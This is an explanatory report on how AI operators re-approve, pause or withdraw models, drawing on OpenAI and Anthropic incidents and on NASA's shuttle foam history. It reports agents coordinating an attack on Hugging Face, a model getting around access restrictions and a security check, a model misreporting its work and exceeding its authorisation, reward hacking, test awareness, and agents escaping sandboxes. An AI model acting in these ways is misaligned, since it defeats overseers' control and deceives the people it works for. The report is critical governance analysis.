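The clearest real case of coordination among many agents began in an OpenAI test of hacking skills in July 2026. About 1,200 agents were supposed to work separately. Instead they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from METR (August 2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*

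Similar agents with similar tasks can act alike without any contact, so 700 agents attacking one company would not by itself prove coordination. The messages are much better evidence of it. METR found that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test was scored, rather than stealing the answers. No one had asked for a joint attack on an outside company, so the attack fits the definition of emergent behaviour, although a hacking test gives agents far more opportunity to attack computers than customer service would.

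The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face, the affected company, disclosed it publicly on 16 July, but OpenAI, the operator, did not trace it to its own agents until 20 July, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

One condition of the test was that the agents were separate, and this had stopped being true without anyone deciding to change it. Earlier findings about how an agent behaved alone no longer applied. Testing more agents one at a time would not have helped much, because 1,200 agents can form about 719,000 pairs and a test of a single agent covers none of them.

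Operators should therefore monitor the conditions under which they judged a behaviour stable, as well as the behaviour itself. The conditions can be easier to monitor because they often have an obvious threshold. For example, if agents are supposed to work alone, the first message between them should trigger an alert.

### Approval that lapses when behaviour changes

Accreditation is an authority's formal decision that a system may be used for a stated purpose. Operators normally seek it again after a declared change, such as a new software release. Richard and colleagues discuss a proposal to also reopen accreditation after a measured change in behaviour, modelled on practice in aviation and nuclear power. For systems with several agents, the trigger would be a change in how the agents interact.

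Suppose a bank uses three agents to process mortgage applications. The first collects documents, the second checks the applicant's income, and the third drafts an offer. Before approval, the bank runs the same applications through the system many times to measure how much the results vary by chance. It records that the checking agent sends 8 to 12 per cent of files back for more information. The approval lists the three agents, their tools and this range, and it lapses if the figure stays outside the range for a week.

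Six months later the figure falls to 2 per cent, although no one has installed a new version. Customers are happy because their offers arrive sooner. The first agent may have become better at collecting documents, or the second may have started to accept whatever it receives. The bank sends all new applications to human staff until it knows which explanation is right. The authority then decides whether to renew, narrow or withdraw the approval.

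Richard and colleagues describe a method that would help the bank find the cause. The bank keeps a frozen copy of the system as approved, including the starting memory, and regularly gives the copy a sample of live applications. If the copy still sends back 10 per cent of the files that the live checker accepts, something in the live system has changed, most likely its memory. If the copy also sends back only 2 per cent of them, the files are probably better. For this comparison, both checkers have to receive the same files from the first agent. The bank can then replace parts of the live checker's memory, keeping everything else unchanged, to find which part is responsible.

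The bank also needs a rule for new agents. A fourth agent that checks property values may do well in its own tests, but it doubles the number of possible pairs of agents from three to six. Richard and colleagues cite the principle that agents that are safe individually may not be safe together. They also cite a rule that follows from it, that the whole system must be reassessed whenever the set of agents changes.

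No one has yet validated thresholds for this kind of re-accreditation, or established whether a fall from 10 per cent to 7 should count and which measures of interaction best predict trouble. Chance variation is another difficulty. In seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, the effects developers reported were smaller than the differences between repeated runs of the same system. Richard and colleagues suggest writing the rule for a class of indicators, so that an operator can later switch to a better measure without renegotiating it. The range should stay fixed until someone approves a new one, since a moving baseline could hide a slow decline.

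### Approving changes in advance

If operators needed a new approval for every change, they would rarely update their systems, even to make them safer. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, addresses this by letting a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes, when it applies to sell a device. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application if it follows the plan. Congress wrote such plans into law in 2022, and the FDA finalised guidance on them for AI software in December 2024.

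In a hypothetical example, software looks for bleeding in brain scans of adults and moves suspicious scans to the top of a radiologist's list. The manufacturer expects hospitals to buy new types of scanner, so it wants to be able to retrain the software on images from those scanners. The first part of its plan describes this modification and its limits. The software will still look only for bleeding, only in adults, and a radiologist will still read every scan.

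The second part is a protocol for making the change. It specifies where the new scans will come from and how the manufacturer will retrain and test the software. For example, the new version might have to find at least 92 per cent of bleeds and wrongly flag no more than 8 per cent of healthy scans, using new scans from hospitals that supplied no training data. It might have to pass separately for each type of scanner, so that good results on old scanners could not make up for poor results on a new type. The protocol also covers how the manufacturer will release the update, inform hospitals and watch for problems afterwards.

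A good protocol specifies the number of scans in the test as well as the pass mark. With 300 bleeds in the test set, a measured rate of 92 per cent has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way, so a version that really finds only 90 per cent could easily pass.

The third part assesses the benefits and risks of the planned changes, alone and in combination, and explains how the protocol controls the risks. For example, retraining the software on data from new scanners might make it perform worse on data from old ones, so the protocol tests it on both.

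Once the FDA has authorised the device with its plan, the manufacturer can retrain and test the software, but it releases only versions that pass and keeps a record of the results. The plan does not cover detecting strokes caused by clots or reading scans of children, so the manufacturer has to go back to the FDA for either use.

### Can a general-purpose model have such a plan?

The scan software suits this arrangement because it has one job, experts can establish the right answer for each scan, and the manufacturer decides when the software changes. A developer assessing a general-purpose model as a whole has none of these advantages. People use the same model to write poems, repair software and ask about chest pain. A list of intended uses could never be complete, so no test set could represent them all.

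The effects of a change are also harder to confine, as the goblins and the insecure-code experiments showed. A plan that authorised retraining to improve a model's coding would have to include tests of much more than coding, and those tests could still miss a behaviour nobody had thought of.

A developer could still make a useful plan for particular properties of a general-purpose model. For example, it could promise not to release any update that makes the model more likely to help with a listed set of crimes, or that makes it give more wrong answers to a fixed set of medical questions. Such a plan would prevent some bad updates, but people might well take it to mean that the updated model is safe for every use, and the plan would not justify that claim.

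Plans are more promising for a single deployment. Richard and colleagues similarly conclude that current methods can't support broad claims about a whole military agent, but that as those methods mature, they could support narrow claims about a defined role in defined conditions. A bank can define the job of its customer-service assistant almost as narrowly as the manufacturer defines the job of the scan software, even though the underlying model could do many other things.

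The bank's plan might allow it to install a new version of the same supplier's model if the version passes three tests. The new version must answer a fixed set of questions about accounts and charges at least as accurately as the old one, attempt no payments in 3,000 varied test sessions, and stay within agreed limits during two weeks with 1 per cent of customers. Even if it attempts no payments in those 3,000 sessions, the true rate could still be about one attempt in 1,000 sessions, so the software around the model should block payments as well. The plan would not cover new tools, memory that carries over from one customer to another, or contact with other agents, each of which would need a new judgement.

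The trial with 1 per cent of customers is the part most likely to reveal something unexpected, if the bank compares the two versions broadly and has people read some of the conversations. But it could easily miss a behaviour that takes months to develop or appears only at full scale. So the bank would need both the plan, for changes it makes deliberately, and behaviour-triggered re-accreditation, for changes that nobody has declared.

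If a bank rents its model from a supplier that can replace it without notice, the bank may learn of a change only from its own monitoring, after customers have been using the new version. The bank's contract should therefore guarantee notice of new versions and access to the old one for long enough to test the new one.

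## How have AI companies decided whether to continue, pause or withdraw?

Before a bank can test a new version of a rented model, the supplier must decide that it is fit to release. OpenAI and Anthropic have described several such decisions since 2025, and others to pause training or withdraw a model already in use. These are the companies' own accounts, and they generally give more detail about what went wrong than about who made the decision or what result would have changed it.

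### The GPT‑4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT‑4o update that the company reversed within days. Sycophancy is the habit of telling people what they want to hear. The updated model flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including new ways of using user feedback, memory and more recent data. One was a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

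OpenAI then checked the combined model in several ways. Offline tests, which score a model's answers to fixed sets of questions, gave generally good results, including on behaviour. Safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. The company also had some tests for deception and hallucination (false statements presented as fact), but used them more to track progress than to stop a release. In an A/B test, the small group of users who received the update seemed to like it. Expert testers also talked to the model, which staff call a "vibe check". Some testers said it felt slightly off, although their main concern was its tone and style.

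None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI staff had discussed the risk in GPT‑4o for some time. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, also already included a rule against sycophancy.

The company therefore had to weigh good figures against a few testers' unease, and it launched because users had responded well. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff could see from early use that the model was not behaving as they expected. They changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the effect, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

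Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) includes some of ChatGPT's answers that users reported. When one user wrote that they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." The brief also raises the questions of who authorised the release and what score the update had to reach. OpenAI answers neither in its account, where it says only that "we" decided.

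### Why users' approval was a biased measure

The people who rated a model's answers had usually written the requests themselves. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who thinks this probably causes sycophancy. Someone who asks whether their business plan is brilliant has a stake in the answer, so a stranger who reads the same exchange is more likely to notice if the plan is bad.

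People also rate an answer soon after reading it, before they have acted on it. Advice to stop taking a medicine may feel supportive at first but cause harm a month later, when nobody goes back to change the rating. The ratings come only from people who choose to give them. Lambert understands why a frustrated user clicks thumbs-down, but has long wondered who regularly clicks thumbs-up.

The A/B test was also weak because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had just trained the model to earn. A good result was evidence that the training had worked, but only weak evidence that the answers had become more helpful. A larger test would have given a more precise result without removing this bias.

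Even if users had rated answers honestly, the company could have missed the worst cases because it looked at totals. Suppose users approve of 80 per cent of the old version's answers. The new version harms the user in 1 per cent of conversations, and every one of those users notices and clicks thumbs-down. In the other conversations, approval rises to 84 per cent because the model is more agreeable. Overall approval rises to about 83 per cent, so the update looks successful to the operator.

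Lambert thinks OpenAI's decision to release the model was harder than it looks in hindsight. He estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before the release, and nearly all were good. Models often seem odd to testers, and researchers build their careers on improving what they can measure. He also rejects the theory that OpenAI wanted a flattering model and withdrew it only because of complaints.

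Testers' unease is weak evidence if they are often uneasy. Suppose one update in ten is bad, and testers feel uneasy about eight in ten bad updates but also three in ten good ones. Out of 100 updates, they would be uneasy about 8 bad ones and 27 good ones, so an update that made them uneasy would have about a 23 per cent chance of being bad. That may not be enough to abandon the update, but it does justify spending a few days asking the testers what bothers them and writing a test for it, especially when some 500 million people use the product each week.

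OpenAI promised to change its rules so that it would formally treat hallucination, deception, and problems with reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, based on testers' judgement or indirect measurements, even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy and, for some releases, an early trial with volunteers. It did not set a pass mark or say who would apply one. When Georgetown Law reviewed the case three months later, OpenAI had published only summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for outside verification.

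### The long-running model that OpenAI paused and brought back

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a decision about a model that only the company's own staff could use. The company had designed the model to work alone for very long periods, and the model had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During limited internal use, staff saw unwanted behaviour that the existing tests had missed.

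In one case, the user told the model to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service. Entrants to the benchmark it was working on were instructed to publish their results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour getting past the restrictions on outside access, where earlier models had given up, and published its results on GitHub. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but pausing the model could not undo the disclosure, because other participants had already seen the method and several later record-breaking entries used it.

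In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it had been given, and deliberately bypassed a security check in the process. OpenAI gives this as an example of why checking actions one at a time is not enough.

The company paused internal access to the model and built new tests from the incidents. It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, which its models had been bad at. It also made sessions easier for users to inspect and added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can halt a session. When the monitor does so, the employee who wants the task finished reviews what happened and can let the model continue if the alarm was false.

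OpenAI checked the monitor by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and the company judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access. When it published its account on 20 July 2026, it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards since redeployment began "several weeks ago".

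### How much did the quiet weeks show?

OpenAI does not give the number of situations it replayed or the share of misbehaviour that the monitor caught. If there were 30 serious cases and the monitor caught them all, it could still miss up to about 10 per cent of such cases in future, by the rule of three. The replay could also include only the kinds of misbehaviour that staff had already noticed. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the replay was not an exact repeat, since the model might act differently the second time.

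How strongly the three weeks without a serious incident suggest an improvement depends on how often such incidents happened before the pause, which OpenAI does not report either. If there had been one a week on average, three weeks without any would happen by luck only about one time in twenty, so they would be good evidence of an improvement. If there had been one a month, three weeks without any would happen about half the time even with no improvement.

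The examples of low-severity misses are also less reassuring than the label. In one, the model explored other computing environments without a good reason and tried unsuccessfully to enter some that belonged to other employees. In another, it issued a command to end every process it had permission to end in its environment, but the command timed out. The damage might have been small even if these actions had succeeded. But an operator that wants to know what a model tends to do should grade an action by the effect it would have had if successful. Exploring other environments is also a milder form of the behaviour that led to the pause, so these misses could be precursors to it.

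The date of the account is a stronger reason for caution. On the same day, OpenAI traced the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents. That attack came from a hacking test, so it does not contradict the claim about employees' use of the long-running model. But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and the most advanced training runs, and had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools. The quiet weeks therefore reflect only the activity that OpenAI was monitoring.

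The evidence still reasonably supported OpenAI's decision to restore limited access for staff, with a monitor that could stop the model. If the decision was wrong, the company had a good chance of noticing and could pause again. The same evidence would have been far too weak to justify a public release or a claim that the model's behaviour was stable.

### The release of GPT‑6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it would not release GPT‑6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and Codex in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model had behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor and did not always report accurately what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking with them.

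Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes the trade-off behind the pause. OpenAI had made progress in reducing "laziness", a model's tendency to give up when a task gets difficult. A more persistent model is more useful for long jobs, but it is also more likely to carry on when it should ask for permission. The same persistence had caused trouble in the long-running model.

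Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users about its work. OpenAI has not published the bar. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that the model did worse than the previous version on two safety tests, which Jain did not identify publicly. Jain explained the decision not to launch, but the press reports do not name the person or committee that made it.

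OpenAI held back a more capable model because of how it behaved, which looks like what it promised to do in May 2025. But the promise was about a harder case, in which the measurements look good and only the testers are worried. GPT‑6.1 Astra's measurements were bad. OpenAI also already had GPT‑6 Astra on the market, so it was giving up an improvement, not its whole product.

Comparing each model with the one before it can miss a gradual rise in misbehaviour, as a moving baseline can. If a company accepts any new version whose rate of misbehaviour is at most 10 per cent higher than the last version's, the rate can rise by 61 per cent over five releases even though each one passes.

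OpenAI continued to release related models. Its *Safety* news page lists a system card for GPT‑6.1 Terra on 26 October, and it later released GPT‑6.2 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the system card for that model and its smaller companion. Both did about as well as GPT‑6 Astra on most alignment tests, but they were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work".

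Jain had cited poor reporting to users as one of two faults that led to the shelving of GPT‑6.1 Astra. GPT‑6.2 Astra may have reported to users much better than the shelved model and only slightly worse than GPT‑6 Astra, or OpenAI may have decided that it could accept more of the fault than it had in September. OpenAI has not published a pass mark, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

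The system card also reports that GPT‑6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than GPT‑6 Astra did. This makes the comparison less reliable, because a model that recognises tests may behave better in them than in use. thezvi argues that similar scores should therefore count as a decline.

### Anthropic's rollback, freeze and pause

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three times the company interrupted its training that year. The first arose from behaviour that staff noticed in February, during reinforcement learning for Claude Mythos Preview. The model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code and replies. Some training tasks mentioned a reviewer, but the notes also appeared in tasks that did not. The model had also learned to add excessive disclaimers and caveats, which earned it a higher score from a reward meant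 to encourage honesty.

Anthropic took these habits as signs of reward hacking. It discarded three days of training, returned to a copy of the model from before the habits appeared, and changed the tasks so that the model would not learn them again. The notes had spread beyond the condition that produced them, as the goblins had spread beyond the Nerdy personality. Anthropic saw this during training, when rolling back meant losing only three days, whereas OpenAI found the cause of its goblins after the next model had begun training. Nobody can say what the notes would have led to, but with so little training to lose, Anthropic didn't need strong evidence that they would lead to anything.

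The second interruption concerned the training environments, the simulated tasks, tools and scoring rules that a model practises on. By spring Anthropic was producing them faster than it could check them. It had also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which it tries to avoid because this could teach a model to hide what it is doing. In April it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the system. Its staff flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments for faults such as impossible tasks or scoring rules that a model could cheat. Each one had to pass a new review before Anthropic used it again.

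In this review, an automated monitor flagged suspect environments and a person decided whether each flag was right. Reviewers wrongly dismissed some flags, and those faulty environments stayed in training. Anthropic says it is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

The third interruption followed the discovery in July that Claude models had gained access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic stopped outside security tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own, and paused the higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It told Axios that the training pauses were meant to give it time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the isolated environments in which its models run (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

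By 31 August most reinforcement learning was running again. Some high-risk environments were still waiting for human review, and others for an improved monitor. Resuming environments separately is more careful than making a single decision for all training, because an environment whose problems are hard to fix doesn't hold up the others, and the company has less reason to declare it safe too early.

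In a security test, Anthropic's monitor blocks a suspicious action, ends the task and alerts a person. If ending the task also gave the model a low score during training, the model would learn to avoid being caught. It could do so by behaving well or by misbehaving in ways the monitor doesn't notice, since both would avoid the low score. Anthropic says it modified the training version of the monitor so as not to reward evasion, but does not explain how.

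### Resuming before the cause is known

Most of this training could resume once new safeguards were in place. Anthropic had not yet established why the models acted as they did, and said its investigation was unfinished. Its preliminary view was that the models had interpreted signs of a real network in a way that let them keep believing the exercise was simulated, and had been willing to cause harm to complete a narrow task.

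It also suspected that faulty training environments had contributed, and tested this by training a model on 80 environments that earlier models had cheated on or that reviewers had found could be cheated. In simulations, the resulting model attacked both internal and outside systems and tried to avoid monitoring. Neither the same model before this training nor Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree. The experiment is good evidence that such environments can cause serious misbehaviour, but weaker evidence that they contributed to the July incidents, because all 80 environments were faulty, while most of those in ordinary training presumably were not.

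A company can reasonably resume before it knows the cause if its safeguards would work whatever the cause. An isolated environment with no route to the internet protects outsiders whether the model is reckless or merely confused. But this only justifies running the model inside that environment. Releasing it would require evidence about its behaviour, and Anthropic's tests had proved a poor source of that evidence. In a later assessment, Anthropic wrote that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests that target the behaviour directly, including a security exercise with no permitted solution.

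### A rule for pausing, and its first tests

OpenAI made similar decisions at the same time. After the Hugging Face incident, it stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-capable tools in its research clusters, then reviewed each kind of work separately before letting it resume. On 18 August it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. Its largest planned training run was still on hold while staff studied smaller ones.

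The same announcement contained a rule for future pauses. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Fortune (2026) described this pause as automatic, but as OpenAI describes it, people carry it out.

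Under the new rule, work stops unless someone can show that nothing is wrong. This reverses the burden of proof from April 2025, when OpenAI went ahead with the GPT‑4o update because nobody could show a problem. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring this rule requires uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

A month later, on 20 September, an unreleased research model gained limited internet access during training that should have been offline. According to Mint, the monitoring system alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, well within the target, but staff took about two and a half hours more to stop the training run. The rule gives staff half an hour to dismiss a highest-priority alert or pause the run, so either they did not follow it or the alert fell into a category with a slower response. An operator that writes such a rule should rehearse it, since how quickly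 people stop a system matters as much as how quickly software raises the alarm.

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. To decide when to resume, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents did escape and reach the internet, through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed these, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training on 1 October. The company said the tests had revealed no easy way for agents to get online without the monitoring system detecting it.

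This was a better test than the replay of past incidents because it looked for unknown weaknesses. However, its conclusion does not rule out routes that take some effort or that the agents used in the test did not find. On 22 October two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, reported further weaknesses that they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

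A pause of 11 days is not necessarily too short. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued in August that what matters is whether companies give themselves enough time to meet a reasonable standard of safety. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports her view and adds that there is no assurance companies will do so. The length of a pause is informative only if people know what the company had to achieve before resuming.

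### Who formally decides?

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out a procedure for the most serious risks. A group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, so the group can't stop a release on its own. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the leadership's decision.

OpenAI's framework sets two capability levels. If a model reaches the High level for a risk such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, OpenAI must reduce the risk sufficiently before deploying the model. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development. Both thresholds concern a model's capabilities rather than its behaviour in use.

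OpenAI classed GPT‑6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity under its framework and released it with safeguards. It held back GPT‑6.1 Astra because the model didn't stay within its authorisation or report its work properly. The framework's capability levels set no limit for either fault. The framework was even less relevant to flattery in GPT‑4o. Georgetown Law notes that ten days before the GPT‑4o update, OpenAI had removed mass manipulation from the risks the framework required it to assess before deployment. The removal probably didn't affect the launch, since nobody was testing for flattery at all.

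OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with laws such as the EU's AI Act, also concerns severe risks. The Model Spec, which OpenAI revised on 29 October 2026, covers ordinary behaviour. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the new version puts faithfulness to human intent first, and that OpenAI's current models do not yet fully reflect it. The Spec states OpenAI's aims, so a model's failure to match it does not automatically block a release.

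By November OpenAI had extended its procedure. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. This makes ordinary misbehaviour a formal part of the process. Decisions at each stage "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, so OpenAI has not committed to consulting the group every time.

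A procedure that depends on the judgement of experienced people can change considerably when they leave, even if its text stays the same. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. The company disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Axios lists several senior safety staff who had left by August, including Jain's predecessor.

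Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also leaves the decision to the company. Earlier versions gave the final say to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, and committed Anthropic to pausing development if safeguards for catastrophic risks were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, relies instead on published safety plans and regular risk reports. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company had dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy, so the earlier commitment was less binding than many people assumed.

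Anthropic's policy, like OpenAI's framework, is about catastrophic risk. Anthropic describes its interruptions in 2026 as choices to put safety before speed when the two conflicted, and does not say that the policy required any of them. The company had given up its general promise to pause six months before it paused some of its training, so it could have chosen not to.

### Did the written criteria come first?

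A company can prohibit a behaviour without having a test for it, or test for it without having decided what result would stop a release. Before the GPT‑4o update, OpenAI had a rule against sycophancy but no tests for it, which it added after the rollback. For the long-running model, the most relevant tests came from the incidents themselves, and OpenAI has not published the result it required before restoring access. By the time of GPT‑6.1 Astra, it had both a general promise and tests that could detect the problem, so this decision comes closest to following existing criteria. OpenAI may also have set a pass mark without publishing it.

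Anthropic set some conditions in advance. When it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in the spring, it gave each team strict criteria to meet before returning to its earlier job, and most teams had met them by early summer. Also that spring, before the July incidents, it made a rule that every repaired training environment must pass review again. It added another condition in response to those incidents, requiring a monitor before it resumed the paused environments in August.

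Companies normally write some criteria after an incident, because nobody can write a test for a behaviour that nobody has imagined. But a company that has already seen the results can choose criteria its system meets, perhaps without intending to deceive, much as the bank could set the permitted rate of apologies at the rate it had observed in its assistant. Criteria written after an incident are a fair test only of later decisions, and only if the company doesn't rewrite them again when they become inconvenient.

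On 28 September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a complete argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI was still writing the framework for such documents at the time. It resumed training only three days later, in October. The Tribune lists security tests, repairs, and better monitoring and shutdown systems as the conditions for that decision, but not written safety documentation.

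## Why do organisations go on accepting a warning sign?

An organisation can write a clear rule in advance and still get used to breaking it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how this happened at NASA before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, and called the process the normalisation of deviance. People depart from their organisation's standard, no disaster follows, and they come to treat the departure as normal. Her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision* popularised the term, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. In 2003, NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after a very similar history.

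### A tank that was supposed to shed nothing

At launch, the orbiter (the winged part that carried the crew) was attached to a large external tank of liquid oxygen and hydrogen. Foam insulation kept ice from forming on the cold tank, where it could fall and damage the orbiter. Falling foam could also damage the orbiter, so NASA's design requirements allowed no debris from the critical zone of the tank, apart from normal surface loss through heating. The tiles and carbon panels that protected the orbiter during re-entry only had to withstand impacts of less than 0.006 foot-pounds, about the energy of a one-cent coin dropped 30 centimetres.

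Foam still came off, and after the first flight, in 1981, NASA had to replace more than 300 tiles. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the official inquiry into the second accident, engineers said they would have had difficulty clearing that flight if they had expected so much debris. Of the 79 missions with available images, 65 showed foam loss.

Each time, the orbiter landed and technicians repaired its tiles. NASA had budgeted for tile repairs since before the first launch, so foam damage looked like more of the same work. Staff gradually began calling it a "turnaround" issue, meaning it affected how soon the orbiter could fly again.

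### From "anomaly" to "in-family"

Some of the largest pieces came from the left bipod ramp, a block of foam shaped by hand where the front of the tank joined the orbiter. NASA normally recorded such a loss as an In-Flight Anomaly. Before the next launch, a named part of the agency had to resolve the problem or prove that it did not threaten the vehicle or crew.

| Launch | Foam lost from the left ramp | What NASA did |
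|---|---|---|
| June 1983 | 48 by 30 cm | Closed the anomaly after repairing the orbiter |
| January 1990 | Part of a gap up to 71 cm across | Made vent holes in nearby foam and closed the anomaly |
| June 1992 | 66 by 25 cm | One office called it an "accepted flight risk", another no safety issue |
| October 1992 | 20 by 10 cm | Did not notice |
| March 1994 | 3 by 8 cm | Did not notice |
| October 2002 | 10 by 13 by 30 cm | Recorded no anomaly |
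| January 2003 | The piece that hit Columbia's wing | Recorded an anomaly after the accident |

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board discovered the two unnoticed losses by making NASA review its old images. Only 72 of the 113 missions had images good enough to show the left ramp, and seven losses in those 72 missions is a rate of about one in ten. Columbia had carried suitable cameras more often than other orbiters, so the five losses found on it don't necessarily indicate a fault in that orbiter. The ramp was visible in images from 26 of Columbia's 28 missions, compared with 14 of Discovery's 30.

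NASA sometimes flew missions while an anomaly was still open. It first launched with an unresolved foam anomaly in 1992, and after heavy tile damage in 1997 it flew nine missions while trying out repairs. But classifying a problem as an anomaly still meant that someone had to produce an answer.

In October 2002 managers decided not to record an anomaly after a piece of the ramp gouged the insulation on one of the booster rockets, although NASA's photo analysts had recommended doing so. They instead gave the tank project an "action" to find the cause. They set a deadline of 5 December, although the next shuttle was due to launch on 10 November, and later postponed it until after Columbia's planned return. The documents for Columbia's pre-launch review did not discuss the lost piece, because the rules required discussion only of anomalies.

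Another label, "in-family", had already made foam seem less urgent. NASA defined an in-family problem as one "previously experienced, analyzed, and understood". It introduced the category after Challenger to give unfamiliar problems more attention, which meant that familiar ones got less. In 1993 it closed foam anomalies from two flights partly because they were in-family.

Foam loss was familiar, but engineers had never established why it happened, so it did not meet NASA's own definition of "in-family". It did not fit "accepted risk" either, since that label was for circumstances considered unlikely to recur. The Board called in-family "a strange term indeed for a violation of system requirements".

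The damage in 1997 was bad enough for NASA to class it as "out-of-family". Engineers sanded and vented the foam until shedding fell to roughly the level of earlier flights. Managers called that level acceptable, although the tank still violated the design requirement.

### What does a safe landing prove?

On 31 October 2002 the manager of the tank project presented the case for flying again. He pointed out in his slides that foam had not caused dangerous damage in 112 flights, and added that the probability of losing foam from the ramp was "no higher/no lower than previous flights". The Board replied that "just as high" would be equally accurate. The manager also wrongly claimed in the slides that the design had not changed.

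Even 112 flights are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. By the rule of three, they are compatible with a risk of up to about 2.7 per cent per flight, which would mean a 75 per cent chance of a disaster within the next 50 flights.

Most of those flights had probably lost no foam from the ramp, so their safe landings were little evidence of what would happen when a large piece came off. NASA knew of only four flights that had lost foam there. Even if such a loss had a 53 per cent chance of destroying the orbiter, all four would have survived about one time in twenty. Including the two losses that NASA had missed lowers the 53 per cent only to 39. These figures hold only if the losses were similar and independent. The true risk may have been far lower, but there were too few safe landings after foam losses to show that.

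NASA's safety office made a different mistake when it estimated a 99 per cent chance that the foam loss would not happen again. It counted only the flights after the last loss it knew of before October 2002, and it treated the right ramp, which had never been seen to lose foam, the same as the left. This gave one loss in 61 flights with two ramps each, or 0.8 per cent per ramp. The left ramps alone had seven losses in 72, or almost 10 per cent.

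Surviving past events also doesn't limit how bad the next one can be. The damage from a foam strike depends on the foam's size, its speed and where it lands. NASA had plenty of experience with damaged tiles, but it had never tested what foam from the ramp would do to the carbon panels on the front edge of the wing. Foam hit Columbia's left wing 81.9 seconds after launch, and the orbiter broke apart on re-entry.

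A safe landing can even be evidence of danger. In December 1988 the shuttle Atlantis returned with one tile missing and 707 marks from debris that had most likely come from a booster. A thick aluminium plate happened to lie under the missing tile, and the mission's commander later said that heat might otherwise have burned through the orbiter's skin. A count of safe landings would have included this flight as a success, although only luck had prevented a much worse result.

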